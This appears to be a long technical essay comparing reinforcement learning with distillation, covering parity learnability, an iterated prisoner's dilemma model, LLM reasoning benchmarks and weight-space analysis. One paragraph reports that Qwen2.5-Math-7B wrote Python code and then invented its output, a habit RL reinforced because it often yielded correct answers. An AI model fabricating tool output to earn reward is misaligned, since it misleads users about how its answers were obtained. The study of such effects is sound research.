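Reachability is informative only if nobody chose the starting weights to fit the target function. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) remark that if the designer knows the function and can choose the start, "one can simply pre-set the net" to compute it. In the terms used here, $\mu$ then puts all its mass on a point inside $\mathcal G$, and $\rho$ is 1 even with a budget of zero steps. Abbe and Sandon suggest asking instead whether training can learn a given function from a random start, and whether it can learn an unknown function from a known class if the designer chooses the start before knowing which function it is.

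The standard test for the second question is a harder version of parity in which only some of the symbols count and the learner has to work out which. Two parities over different subsets of symbols are uncorrelated on random strings. A network that has found a nearly correct subset therefore does no better than one that has found a completely wrong one, and its gradient contains almost no information about how to improve. If 15 out of 30 symbols count, there are about 155 million possible subsets.

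Abbe and Sandon prove that gradient descent on the full data, or on large enough batches, can't learn these hidden parities from any start. The theorem assumes some random noise in each gradient, and network sizes and step counts that grow no faster than a power of the string's length. If training uses one example at a time, however, a network can learn them from a specially designed start that does not depend on the hidden subset. The designed network in effect runs another learning algorithm inside itself, so this result is about what is possible in principle. Still, it shows that how hard a function is to learn can depend on the batch size as well as on the function.

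Random starts are closer to practice, and *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition for them that one can check before training. If the squared correlation between a neuron's initial output and the target function, averaged over random starts, is negligible for every neuron, noisy gradient descent can't learn a version of the function padded with irrelevant inputs in any reasonable number of steps. The theorem covers fully connected networks with independently drawn weights and uniformly random inputs. It doesn't cover parity over all the symbols without padding, where failure remains a conjecture for the usual starting distributions. Training does learn this unpadded parity when the starting weights are exactly $1$ or $-1$ and the neurons compute a cosine.

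An RL failure from small random weights therefore can't be compared cleanly with a distillation from a different initialization. Both should use the same $\mu$.

### Supervising the intermediate steps

The training signal can matter as much as where training starts. One way to compute parity is to go through the string and keep a running answer, flipping it at every 1. A network that writes down the running answer at each step has a much easier task, because each new answer depends only on the previous answer and the next symbol. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way and found that its solutions were no longer fragile, even on strings of about 300 symbols.

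In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved a sharper contrast for hidden parities. They split the problem into a tree, in which the network multiplies pairs of relevant symbols (written as $1$ and $-1$), then pairs of those products, and so on until one answer remains. With eight relevant symbols, this takes seven multiplications.

A hidden parity is the product of an unknown subset of the input symbols. If the loss scores only the final answer, no method that takes a polynomial number of gradient steps in the input length is guaranteed to do better than guessing. This holds for any differentiable model whose gradients are not enormous, provided that the number of relevant symbols grows in proportion to the input length and that an adversary may add an exponentially small error to each gradient. If the loss also scores the intermediate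 products, and training supplies the correct earlier products at each step, a transformer can learn the parity in a single gradient update.

The simplified transformer has one layer, attention that depends only on position, and a fixed function that turns the average of two symbols into their product, so the design already contains the operation that the task needs. But the negative result still applies to this design when the loss scores only the final answer. With the same architecture, different supervision makes a practically impossible problem solvable in one step.

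Distillation in the dilemma resembles the supervised version. The teacher supplies a separate target for each of the five situations, so the student never has to infer from a total score which of its moves was right. RL gives the agent a return that combines the consequences of many moves, both its own and its partner's.

### Why reward is a weaker signal than imitation

The two update rules differ even for a single weight. Let $p$ be the probability of cooperating in some situation, and let $g$ be the extra return from cooperating there instead of defecting. If the agent meets this situation once per game, its expected policy-gradient step is proportional to

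$$p\,(1-p)\,g ,$$

whereas distillation from a teacher that cooperates there gives a step proportional to $1-p$. The additional factor $p$ appears because the agent learns about an action by trying it. An action with a probability of 0.0001 contributes to the average gradient only in the rare games where it occurs. The teacher's probabilities are available whether or not the student ever makes the move.

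With $g=1$ and very small steps, RL needs about 19 times as much training as distillation to raise $p$ from 0.01 to one half. Starting from 0.0001, it needs nearly 1,000 times as much. An exact gradient removes sampling noise but keeps the factor $p$, so the delay remains, and whether RL reaches the target policy depends heavily on the training budget.

Long sequences make this problem much worse. Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 if both players make ten cooperative moves in a row and nothing otherwise, and the agent has a separate weight for each move. Two players who choose each move by coin toss succeed about once in a million games, so a run of 100,000 games has only a 9% chance of including a success. In every other game the agent receives no reward and so learns nothing. The exact gradient for each weight is about 0.0000005. Distillation that weights the ten situations equally has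 a gradient of 0.05 for each weight, about 100,000 times larger. Both methods start with the same network and weights, and the reward does favour cooperation, yet RL would probably fail within any ordinary training budget.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is not like this at the start of training. Two coin-tossers meet all four outcomes equally often, so RL gets plenty of data about each of them. The direction of the gradient is the trouble. Against a partner that tosses a coin whatever happens, cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3, and neither move affects what the partner does next. These are the first steps of the two methods in the five-weight network, when all the weights are zero:

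| Situation | Step under RL | Step under distillation from tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.38 | +0.10 |
| CC | −0.84 | +0.10 |
| CD | −0.84 | −0.10 |
| DC | −0.84 | +0.10 |
| DD | −0.84 | −0.10 |

The RL steps are larger, and every one of them makes cooperation less likely. More samples would only make the estimate of this direction more accurate. Later, once each agent cooperates just 1% of the time, mutual cooperation (CC) occurs about once in 10,000 rounds, so lack of data becomes a second obstacle.

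The sign of the RL step depends on the partner. Suppose the agent still tosses a coin, but its partner cooperates with probability 0.79 after the agent has cooperated and 0.21 after it has defected. Cooperating now earns enough in the next round to make up for what the agent loses in this one, so the agent's first step raises all five weights. In the five-weight network, such a partner has weights of about 1.3 and −1.3, which a random start with weights near zero will almost never produce.

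## Imitation and reinforcement learning compared on the same network

Mathematics and programming problems allow a simpler comparison than the dilemma does, because the language model solving them is the only agent and its reward depends only on its own answer. Several groups have trained one copy of a pretrained model with RL and another to imitate a teacher. If the imitator scores higher, a partner's incentives cannot explain the difference.

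### The DeepSeek and Mistral comparisons

DeepSeek published the best-known comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), using two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained language model with 32 billion parameters. The RL copy attempted problems in mathematics, programming and science, and its reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, and the run lasted over 10,000 steps, so the model learned from more than five million of its own attempts. The other copy received no RL. It learned to reproduce 800,000 texts generated with R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model of 671 billion parameters, and went through them two or three times.

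In *Magistral* (2025), Mistral ran a similar test on Mistral Small 3, a 24-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions. The teacher was Magistral Medium, which Mistral had trained by RL without any reasoning examples from another model. Mistral also trained a third copy of Mistral Small 3 by distillation and then RL.

| Test (% correct) | DeepSeek: RL | DeepSeek: distilled | Mistral: RL | Mistral: distilled | Mistral: distilled, then RL |
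|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 65.8 | 65.4 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | – | – | 51.9 | 55.6 | 62.8 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 95.4 | 93.2 | 95.9 |
| GPQA | 55.0 | 62.1 | 68.8 | 63.4 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 46.4 | 52.2 | 55.8 |

AIME is a mathematics competition for high-school students, MATH-500 is a set of generally easier mathematics problems, GPQA covers graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench covers programming.

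DeepSeek's distilled copy of Qwen2.5-32B scored higher than the RL-trained copy on every test. Its 72.6% on AIME 2024 proves that the network can represent a policy with that score. It doesn't prove that the network can represent R1's policy, which scored 79.8%. If the test problems resemble the training problems, the result also suggests that the RL run ended well below the reward the network could have earned. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where neither player alone can move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

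Mistral's results are close to a tie. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports higher average scores for distillation in both comparisons, 71.55 to 58.45 for DeepSeek and 60.71 to 58.91 for Mistral, and concludes that distillation is "a necessary ingredient for strong performance at smaller scales". The Mistral average supports this only weakly because, unlike the DeepSeek average, it includes scores for the most common of 64 answers. Over Mistral's seven single-attempt scores, distillation leads by only 54.2 to 53.8. On the four of these tests also used in the DeepSeek comparison, RL leads by 69.1 to 68.6. Mistral also used AIME 2024 to choose which version of the distilled model to keep, which probably inflates that model's scores slightly.

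The two companies used different base models, teachers, data and RL code, so nobody can say which of these explains the different results. But Mistral's result shows that a model of this size can learn to reason well without a teacher.

DeepSeek had also tried RL on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. It took this as a sign that RL depends on "the underlying model capacity". Yet DeepSeek's distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, so a network of that size can represent a much better policy than RL found. If limited capacity caused the RL runs to fail, it did so by preventing RL from learning such a policy.

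### Changing only the recipe

*DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, started from the same Qwen2.5-32B and at first did worse than DeepSeek had. Both groups used an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

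The update makes answers with a positive $\hat A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $\hat A_i$ less likely. The team then changed the recipe one step at a time.

| Recipe, each row adding to the one above | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Let unlikely words gain probability faster | 38 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
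| Give each word fragment equal weight, so that long answers count for more | 42 |
| Replace problems on which every answer is right or every answer is wrong | 50 |

Plain GRPO treated an answer that was cut off at the length limit as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound. It also gave no benefit for raising a word's probability by more than 20% in one update. This limited a word with a probability of 0.01 to 0.012, but had no effect on a word already at 0.9. The final recipe beat DeepSeek's 47% in half as many training steps.

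*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) infers from DeepSeek's results that the bottleneck for small models is "exploration, not representation". The distilled models rule out representation as the bottleneck, but they don't show that exploration is the cause. In *DAPO*, the change aimed most directly at exploration added 2 points, while two changes to how overlong answers were treated together added 9. These gains may depend on the order in which the changes were added, but at least part of the problem was a noisy reward.

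"RL failed" therefore means that one recipe failed. With 45% on AIME 2024 as the target, plain GRPO failed and the revised recipe succeeded, using the same network and the same starting weights. Runs of this size are expensive, so there is little published evidence on how often each recipe would succeed. A single failed run shows only, with 95% confidence, that the recipe succeeds less than 95% of the time.

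The model trained with the revised recipe still scored far below the distilled model's 72.6%. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result than DAPO's from the same base model, using seven changes to a different RL algorithm.

### Measuring a model's range by repeated sampling

An RL-trained model might score higher because it has learned new solutions or because it now produces old ones more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

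$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 2%, and RL changes these rates to 95% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 3.5% to 47.5%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained models did better at small $k$, but their base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. A model trained with the DAPO recipe also fell behind its base model as $k$ grew. On AIME 2024, a base model could solve almost every problem that its RL-trained version could.

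They read the base model's reasoning on the AIME problems it rarely solved, because lucky guesses could inflate pass@k. Setting aside one ambiguous case, five of the six problems had at least one sound solution. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the RL-trained model's answers, although they checked this on only two problems.

The paper concludes from these results that current RL stays within the range of the base model. That range depends on the number of attempts. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so 256 failures in a row show only that $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is probably below 1.2%. RL can stall when $p$ is small, as it can with any rare action.

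By contrast, a copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from R1 scored clearly above its base model at every $k$, which suggests that it learned solutions the base model almost never produces. This part of the argument rests on a single distilled model.

They also compared six RL algorithms, including DAPO, and found little difference. Each left pass@1 about 43 points below the base model's pass@256 on problems similar to the training set. This seems hard to reconcile with the 20-point gain that the DAPO team reported. But the comparison used shorter answers, so DAPO's corrections for overlong answers may have had less to fix.

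### A comparison that favours RL

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about how companies can stop competitors from copying their models. Javaheri and colleagues also trained each of eight base models separately by imitation and by reinforcement learning, using the same questions. Reinforcement learning gave the higher average score across three mathematics tests for seven of the eight models.

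| Base model | Untrained (%) | RL (%) | Distilled (%) | Distilled, then RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 40.3 | 35.8 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 64.6 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 72.6 | 71.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 82.2 | 80.1 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 | 79.3 | 84.7 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 24.3 | 19.8 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 64.7 | 36.6 | – |
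| Gemma2-2B | 10.6 | 14.7 | 13.5 | 21.5 |

Here "untrained" means that the model has had only its pretraining.

Differences in the teacher and the data probably explain part of the contrast with DeepSeek. Most students learned from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained with RL, and they trained on one answer per question, in a single pass. DeepSeek's students had a far stronger teacher and 800,000 examples. But more of the same data may not have helped, since extra answers per question and extra passes through the data slightly lowered the smallest student's score.

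The tests also matter, because they are easier than AIME and Javaheri and colleagues allowed only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) per answer, compared with DeepSeek's 32,768. When they switched Qwen2.5-7B's teacher to Qwen3-14B, the student's average fell from 80.1% to 54.4%, well below its score before any training. The student probably learned to write long solutions and ran out of tokens.

The comparison for Qwen2.5-32B used released models, which different groups had trained on different data. The DAPO model averaged 93.6% and a model distilled from R1 averaged 91.4%. On AIME 2024, however, distillation leads by more than 22 points in the published scores. The distilled model got 90.2% on MATH-500 in this test, while DeepSeek reported 94.3% for what appears to be the same model. In the test, the models had a shorter limit and always produced the most likely next token, which DeepSeek warns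 makes long-reasoning models repeat themselves. The 2-point lead for RL therefore applies to short answers on fairly easy problems.

Another RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B, from the SimpleRL-Zoo project, averaged only 85.1% on these tests. Comparing the distilled model with that version alone would suggest that distillation beats RL on this network, but comparing it with the DAPO model suggests the opposite.

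The exception among the eight smaller models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, tended to write Python code and then make up the output. This often gave the right answer, so RL reinforced it. The teacher's solutions contained no code, and distillation removed this behavior. A reward for correct answers can thus strengthen a mediocre method because it sometimes works, even though the network can represent a better one.

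On the three models for which they plot pass@k, Javaheri and colleagues agree with Yue, Chen and colleagues about range. RL gave the higher accuracy on one attempt, but distillation raised pass@k more at large $k$. They offer a mathematical reason, which they call speculative. Imagine a perfect teacher $\pi^*$ that gives an answer $y$ with reward $r(y)$ a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Then

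$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)=-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}[r]-H(\pi_\theta)+\text{constant},$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how varied the model's answers are. Minimising this divergence is the same as maximising reward plus a bonus of $\beta H$, which is a common form of RL. The imitation loss has the two policies in the opposite order. It heavily penalises a student that gives a low probability to something the teacher often does, so the student has to cover all of the teacher's solutions and may produce some mistakes in between. The RL objective mainly penalises wrong answers, and with a small entropy bonus a model loses little by dropping one correct solution if it keeps another.

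### Adding a little guidance to RL

Combining imitation with RL did best in all five cases where Javaheri and colleagues tried it, and on most of Mistral's tests. The idea is older than reasoning models. In 2018, a method called kickstarting added a teacher-imitation term to an RL agent's loss.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher only on problems where plain RL gets no learning signal. If every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, every advantage $\hat A_i$ is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the reward-driven update. For a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 has a 98% chance of containing no correct answer.

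They first sampled 256 answers per problem to find the limit of what the model could solve. They then trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit, followed by GRPO. After three such rounds, average pass@256 over five models and three tests was 9.8 points above that of the base models. With RL alone, it was 0.5 points below, which broadly supports Yue, Chen and colleagues.

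The title credits RL with the gain, but the procedure includes imitation, so the result is not evidence that reward alone can reach those solutions. It suggests that very few examples can be enough to give RL something to reinforce. Cai and colleagues also cite studies more favourable to plain RL. Some of these assessed the reasoning as well as the answer, and another trained for longer under careful control.

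### Pretrained starts and the teacher's information

In most of these comparisons, both copies start from the same weights, which is one condition for a fair test. But those weights come from pretraining on large amounts of text, which may include worked solutions and even the output of other reasoning models. DeepSeek ran one of its RL experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B because that model came out before the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1. After RL, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version. So RL can improve a model that has not seen output from reasoning models, but a pretrained model is still very far from one with random weights.

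The distilled copies also receive information that the RL copies do not. R1's texts contain the results of RL on a network about twenty times larger than Qwen2.5-32B, and DeepSeek reports that training R1 took 147,000 hours of processor time. Imitation could reach the policy in the smaller network partly because RL had already found a similar one in the larger network. The gap between 47.0% and 72.6% therefore reflects R1's discoveries as well as the difference between the two training methods.

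Reward and imitation at least both favour correct answers in these tasks, but in the dilemma they conflict in most situations at the first training step.

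## Whether distilled weights are typical of trained ones

After distilling cooperation into the agent's network, a researcher might change the weights slightly to see whether cooperation survives, or restart RL from them. These experiments test the region around the distilled weights. For the results to be evidence about the cooperative weights that RL would reach, those weights must resemble the distilled ones. They may not, because distillation reached its weights by a different route.

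### A definition of atypical weights

Choose a measurable property $m$ of a network's weights. Let $\theta_D$ be the distilled weights, $\theta_{RL}$ the weights at which an RL run ends, and $\mathcal G$ the target set of cooperative weights. The distilled weights are atypical in $m$ if

$$\Pr\big[\,m(\theta_{RL})\ge m(\theta_D)\;\big|\;\theta_{RL}\in\mathcal G\,\big]$$

is close to 0 or 1. The condition limits the comparison to RL runs that ended in cooperation. If there are none, nobody can estimate this probability, and cooperative weights from a modified RL method have to stand in. Four properties matter most.

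| Property | Measurement | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Height of the barrier on the straight line to another cooperative network | The order of the neurons affects it |
| Curvature | How sharply the slope of the return changes near the weights | The scale of the weights affects it |
| Volume | Share of random weight changes of a given size that leave the policy cooperative | The scale of the weights affects it |
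| Internal representation | Whether the neurons treat the same situations as similar | It can differ from layer to layer |

In the five-weight network, each policy corresponds to exactly one setting of the weights, so a distilled network and an RL network with the same policy have the same weights. In networks with hidden neurons, which sit between input and output, different weights can produce the same policy, so distilled weights may not be typical of trained ones.

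### Why distance alone shows nothing

An example network has two hidden neurons and one input $x$, which is 1 at the start or if the partner just cooperated, and −1 if the partner just defected. Each neuron multiplies $x$ by its incoming weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network multiplies each output by its neuron's outgoing weight and adds the results. The same formula as in the five-weight network turns this sum into a probability of cooperating.

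| Network | Neuron 1: incoming, outgoing | Neuron 2: incoming, outgoing | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4.6 | −1, −4.6 | Tit-for-tat |
| B | −1, −4.6 | 1, 4.6 | Tit-for-tat |
| C | 1, 4.6 | −1, 4.6 | Always cooperates |

B is A with its two neurons swapped, so the two give the same probabilities, 0.99 and 0.01, in every situation. Yet their weights are 13.3 apart, while A is only 9.2 from C, which has a different policy. Halfway between A and B, all four weights are zero and the network chooses each action with probability 0.5. Two copies of this network earn 22.5 each in the endless discounted game, compared with 29.0 for two copies of A or B, whose rare slips set off alternating defections. This drop in earnings between A and B is a barrier that exists only because their neurons are in a different order.

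Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the policy unchanged. Because of this permutation symmetry, a layer of 20 neurons has about $2.4\times10^{18}$ equivalent orders. A large distance or a high barrier between distilled and RL weights therefore doesn't show that the distilled weights are atypical unless the neurons have been matched first.

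*How Good is a Single Basin?* (Lion, Noci and colleagues, 2024) tests how far matching helps. According to the permutation hypothesis, the neurons of independently trained networks that are wide enough can be reordered so that the straight line between any two networks has no barrier. Lion and colleagues averaged the weights of five ResNet-20 image classifiers in random proportions. On pictures in ten categories, the averaged networks scored 72 percentage points below the originals. Matching each network to one reference network cut the gap to 26 points, and matching all five to one another cut it to 15. On pictures in 100 categories, joint matching cut the gap only from 68 points to 41. Either these networks lie in different places, or they were too narrow for the hypothesis to apply, or the matching algorithm missed the best order.

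Curvature has a similar problem. Making a neuron's incoming weight in network A ten times larger and its outgoing weight ten times smaller leaves the policy unchanged, but makes the curvature along the outgoing weight 100 times greater. Curvature also depends on how long the network was trained. In the five-weight network, the curvature of the imitation loss along a weight is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of cooperating, so the loss looks about 100 times flatter for a student that has reached 0.9999 than for one at 0.99. A fair comparison needs networks with matching probabilities and a common scale for the weights.

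### Where students end up

Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020), in *Transferring Inductive Biases Through Knowledge Distillation*, found that a student's weights depend on its teacher. They used two designs for recognising handwritten digits: a convolutional network, whose structure helps it recognise a digit anywhere in the picture, and a fully connected network, which lacks that structure. All training used centred digits.

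| Fully connected network trained on | Accuracy on ordinary digits (%) | Accuracy on shifted digits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 98.5 | 37.3 |
| A fully connected teacher | 98.5 | 39.5 |
| A convolutional teacher | 98.8 | 51.0 |

The student gained part of the convolutional teacher's advantage on shifted digits, although it was never trained on them. The three networks perform almost identically on ordinary digits.

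In an appendix, Abnar and colleagues describe training pairs of fully connected networks from the same starting weights, but with different random seeds for choices such as the order of the examples. They then measured the loss along the straight line between each pair's final weights.

| Pair of networks | Barrier |
|---|---|
| Both trained on labels | Large |
| Both distilled from the same teacher | Small |
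| Distilled from different kinds of teacher | Larger than for the same teacher |
| One distilled, one trained on labels | Present, and larger if the teacher was convolutional |

Two networks trained on labels are also far apart, so a barrier between a student and one of them would be expected even if distillation changed nothing. The last row therefore doesn't prove that distilled weights are atypical. The growth of the barrier when the teacher is of a different kind is better evidence. The experiment also used a single starting point for each pair and did not match up the neurons, so it doesn't show whether students of one teacher would still be close together after different random starts.

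The barrier between students of the same teacher is small, so five students that learned from one tit-for-tat teacher may match on every property because they share a teacher. Their similarity would then be weak evidence about cooperative weights in general.

Distillation can also move a network in ways that the teacher's knowledge does not explain. In *Random Teachers are Good Teachers*, Sarnthein, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) used untrained teachers with random weights. Even a student that started almost exactly at its teacher's weights, which solve the distillation task perfectly, moved a considerable distance and settled in a different minimum, separated from the teacher by a barrier. In the experiment by Stanton and colleagues, by contrast, students that started much farther away found the teacher's solution, possibly because their teachers had been trained.

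Sarnthein and colleagues then trained classifiers on labelled pictures, starting from the student's weights. Runs that saw the data in different orders all ended in roughly the same low-loss region. Runs from the untrained teacher's weights ended with much larger loss barriers between them. If this carries over to games, several RL runs that start from one distilled network will tend to end up alike, and their agreement won't be evidence about RL from random weights.

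Two networks in the same low-loss region can still behave differently. Lion and colleagues used distillation to recreate, inside one region, much of the variety found among independently trained networks. So a comparison of distilled and trained networks has to measure the other properties as well as which region the weights are in.

### The same output from different internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that have nearly identical outputs but very different internals. The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation from 15 candidates. A small network produces each picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returning a colour. The picture therefore shows the network's response to every input, so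 there is no equivalent of an unseen off-path situation.

One of these networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted it to an ordinary layered design, gave that design fresh random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. This is distillation in all but the exact form of the loss. The copy's picture was effectively identical to the original. (Training failed on the original, unlayered design, although the evolved weights show that the design can draw the skull.)

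In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the copy, the two sides become symmetric only at the output. Changing one suitable weight in the evolved network opens the skull's mouth or makes it wink, while changing a weight in the copy distorts the picture incoherently. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's internals a "fractured entangled representation": the network computes one regularity in several separate pieces, and those pieces interfere with unrelated features. Looking at combinations of neurons instead of single ones gave the same impression. In a second case, a butterfly, the copy's internal patterns are asymmetric and ignore the butterfly's visible structure, as Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) note in *Are UFOs Real?*

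The evidence comes from a few small networks, and Kumar and colleagues judged it largely by eye. They call their setting a toy domain and don't claim that all gradient descent has this effect. They also compare gradient descent with evolution guided by people, while the dilemma requires a comparison between two kinds of gradient training, distillation and RL. They suspect that training toward any single fixed objective tends to fracture a network. RL against a fixed partner has such an objective, so distilled and RL-trained networks might both be fractured, which would make the distilled weights typical. RL against a learning partner has a changing objective, and its effect is harder to predict.

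Two studies of classifiers suggest that the effect of distillation can be modest. In *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics*, Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) trained a small image classifier either on labels or on a larger network's outputs. The best distilled student reached 85.2% accuracy, and the best student trained on labels reached 83.0%. The two kinds of student resembled the teacher about equally in the early layers and differed mainly in the last few. Abnar and colleagues found that a teacher with the same architecture as the student did not significantly change the student's internal representation in the digit experiments, while a convolutional teacher made a fully connected student's representation more like its own.

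### Why internals matter for further training

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether networks with the same output respond differently to more training. In the simplest case, the target is $y=|x|$. They built one network by hand as $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$ and trained others of the same overall size from random weights on 101 points. They then trained every network on positive $x$ only, moving the target's slope from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times, and measured the error on negative $x$.

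The hand-built network kept the untrained half far more accurate when the slope changed in small steps, but it also lost some accuracy when the slope changed in a single large step. It had no advantage when the new target was a saw-tooth pattern, which does not fit its structure. The Picbreeder networks also forgot less than their gradient-trained copies in four tasks that suited their structure, but they forgot badly when the task was to paint an X on one side of the skull. These results replace a visual judgement with a measured effect, but they are not independent confirmation, because Lehman and Stanley also worked on the skull study.

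Something similar can happen in the dilemma. Compare the five-weight network with a network that has one weight $w$ and cooperates with probability $1/(1+e^{-wx})$, where $x$ records the partner's last move as before. When all weights are zero, both networks toss a coin in every situation, and against a coin-tossing partner the first RL step lowers all five weights, as before. In the one-weight network, the effects after the partner's cooperation and after its defection cancel, so the step for $w$ comes from the opening move alone:

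$$-0.38-0.84-0.84+0.84+0.84=-0.38 .$$

A lower $w$ makes the agent less likely to cooperate after the partner cooperates and more likely to cooperate after the partner defects. The two networks start with the same policy, partner and reward, but RL moves them toward different policies. A larger network could have either arrangement of weights, so its policy alone isn't enough to predict its next RL step.

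### The inference from the neighbourhood

Suppose that a researcher restarts RL at the distilled weights and cooperation soon collapses. The argument from this result to a claim about RL in general has these parts:

1. The distilled weights produce a cooperative policy.
2. RL that starts from these weights moves away from cooperation.
3. The distilled weights resemble the cooperative weights that RL would reach, in whatever respects cause the movement.
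4. Therefore RL would also move away from cooperative weights that it reached itself.

The existence proof needs only the first premise, so it holds however atypical the weights are. The conclusion in line 4 also needs the third premise, which may be false if the weights are atypical. If the distilled network is unusually fragile, RL might move away from its weights but stay at weights that RL had reached itself. If the network is unusually robust, the opposite might happen.

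Results about the speed or direction of learning depend on the third premise, but some other conclusions don't. Always-defect scores 14 against tit-for-tat whatever weights produce tit-for-tat, so calculations of what scores well against a given policy hold without the premise. So do theorems about every solution, such as Hahn and Rofin's result that all transformers computing parity on long strings are fragile.

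### Paths between good solutions

One reply is that separate solutions may not be as separate as they look. Mode connectivity is the finding that a path of low loss often joins two independently trained networks, even when the straight line between them crosses a barrier. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, counts it among the relatively distinctive features of deep networks. To find a path between weights $w_a$ and $w_b$, a researcher can go straight from $w_a$ to a bend at $\theta$ and then straight to $w_b$, and train $\theta$ to minimise the average loss on the way:

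$$\ell(\theta)=\int_0^1 L\big(\phi_\theta(t)\big)\,dt ,$$

where $\phi_\theta(t)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way along.

Gotmare and colleagues trained one image classifier with a standard recipe and six others, each with a change to the batch size, optimizer, learning-rate schedule, regularization, starting weights or training images. They found a path through weight space from the standard network to each of the others, with almost no loss of accuracy along the way. If such different recipes lead to connected solutions, distillation and RL might too.

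The two-neuron example shows how this can happen. If we add a third neuron with an outgoing weight of zero, we can give it neuron 1's incoming weight, then gradually transfer neuron 1's outgoing weight to it without changing the sum. Neuron 1 can then replace neuron 2 in the same way, and neuron 2 can replace the third neuron. This path leads from A to B, and the network plays tit-for-tat at every point on it. No such path exists with only the original two neurons, because each incoming weight has to change sign, and when one passes through zero, the other neuron alone can't respond to both of the partner's moves. Connectivity may therefore depend on spare capacity, which a small policy network might lack.

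The third premise also requires more than the existence of a path. The two endpoints can still differ in curvature and internal representation, and the search for a path uses both, whereas an RL run has neither endpoint.

Results for classifiers may also fail to carry over to returns. A classifier's loss is an average over a fixed set of pictures, but in a game, changing the policy also changes which situations come up, so a small imitation loss can accompany a large loss of return. Return also depends on the partner, so a path with constant return in self-play can connect a policy that punishes defection to one that rewards it. In the five-weight network, the straight path from error-free tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation changes only the weights for CD and DD. Two copies of the policy earn 30 each at every point on this path, while the return of an always-defect partner rises from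 14 at the start to 32 halfway and 50 at the end.

### A control with several students

The cleanest comparison holds the policy fixed and varies the training. If a modified RL method does produce cooperation, perhaps by taking the partner's learning into account, a researcher can train two new networks to imitate the policy from each successful run. These networks start from new random weights, drawn from the same distribution as the RL run's initial weights. Each successful run then gives three networks with nearly the same policy, one trained by RL and two by imitation.

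Within each set, the researcher matches up the neurons and measures the three barriers. If the training method makes no difference to location, the two students will be the closest pair in about a third of the sets. Each of the other properties has one value per network. The probability that the RL network has the highest of the three values in all five independent sets, or the lowest in all five, by chance is $2/3^5$, or 0.8%. With four properties to test, a reasonable threshold for each is 1.25%, so five successful RL runs are enough to detect a completely consistent difference, though a less consistent one would need more.

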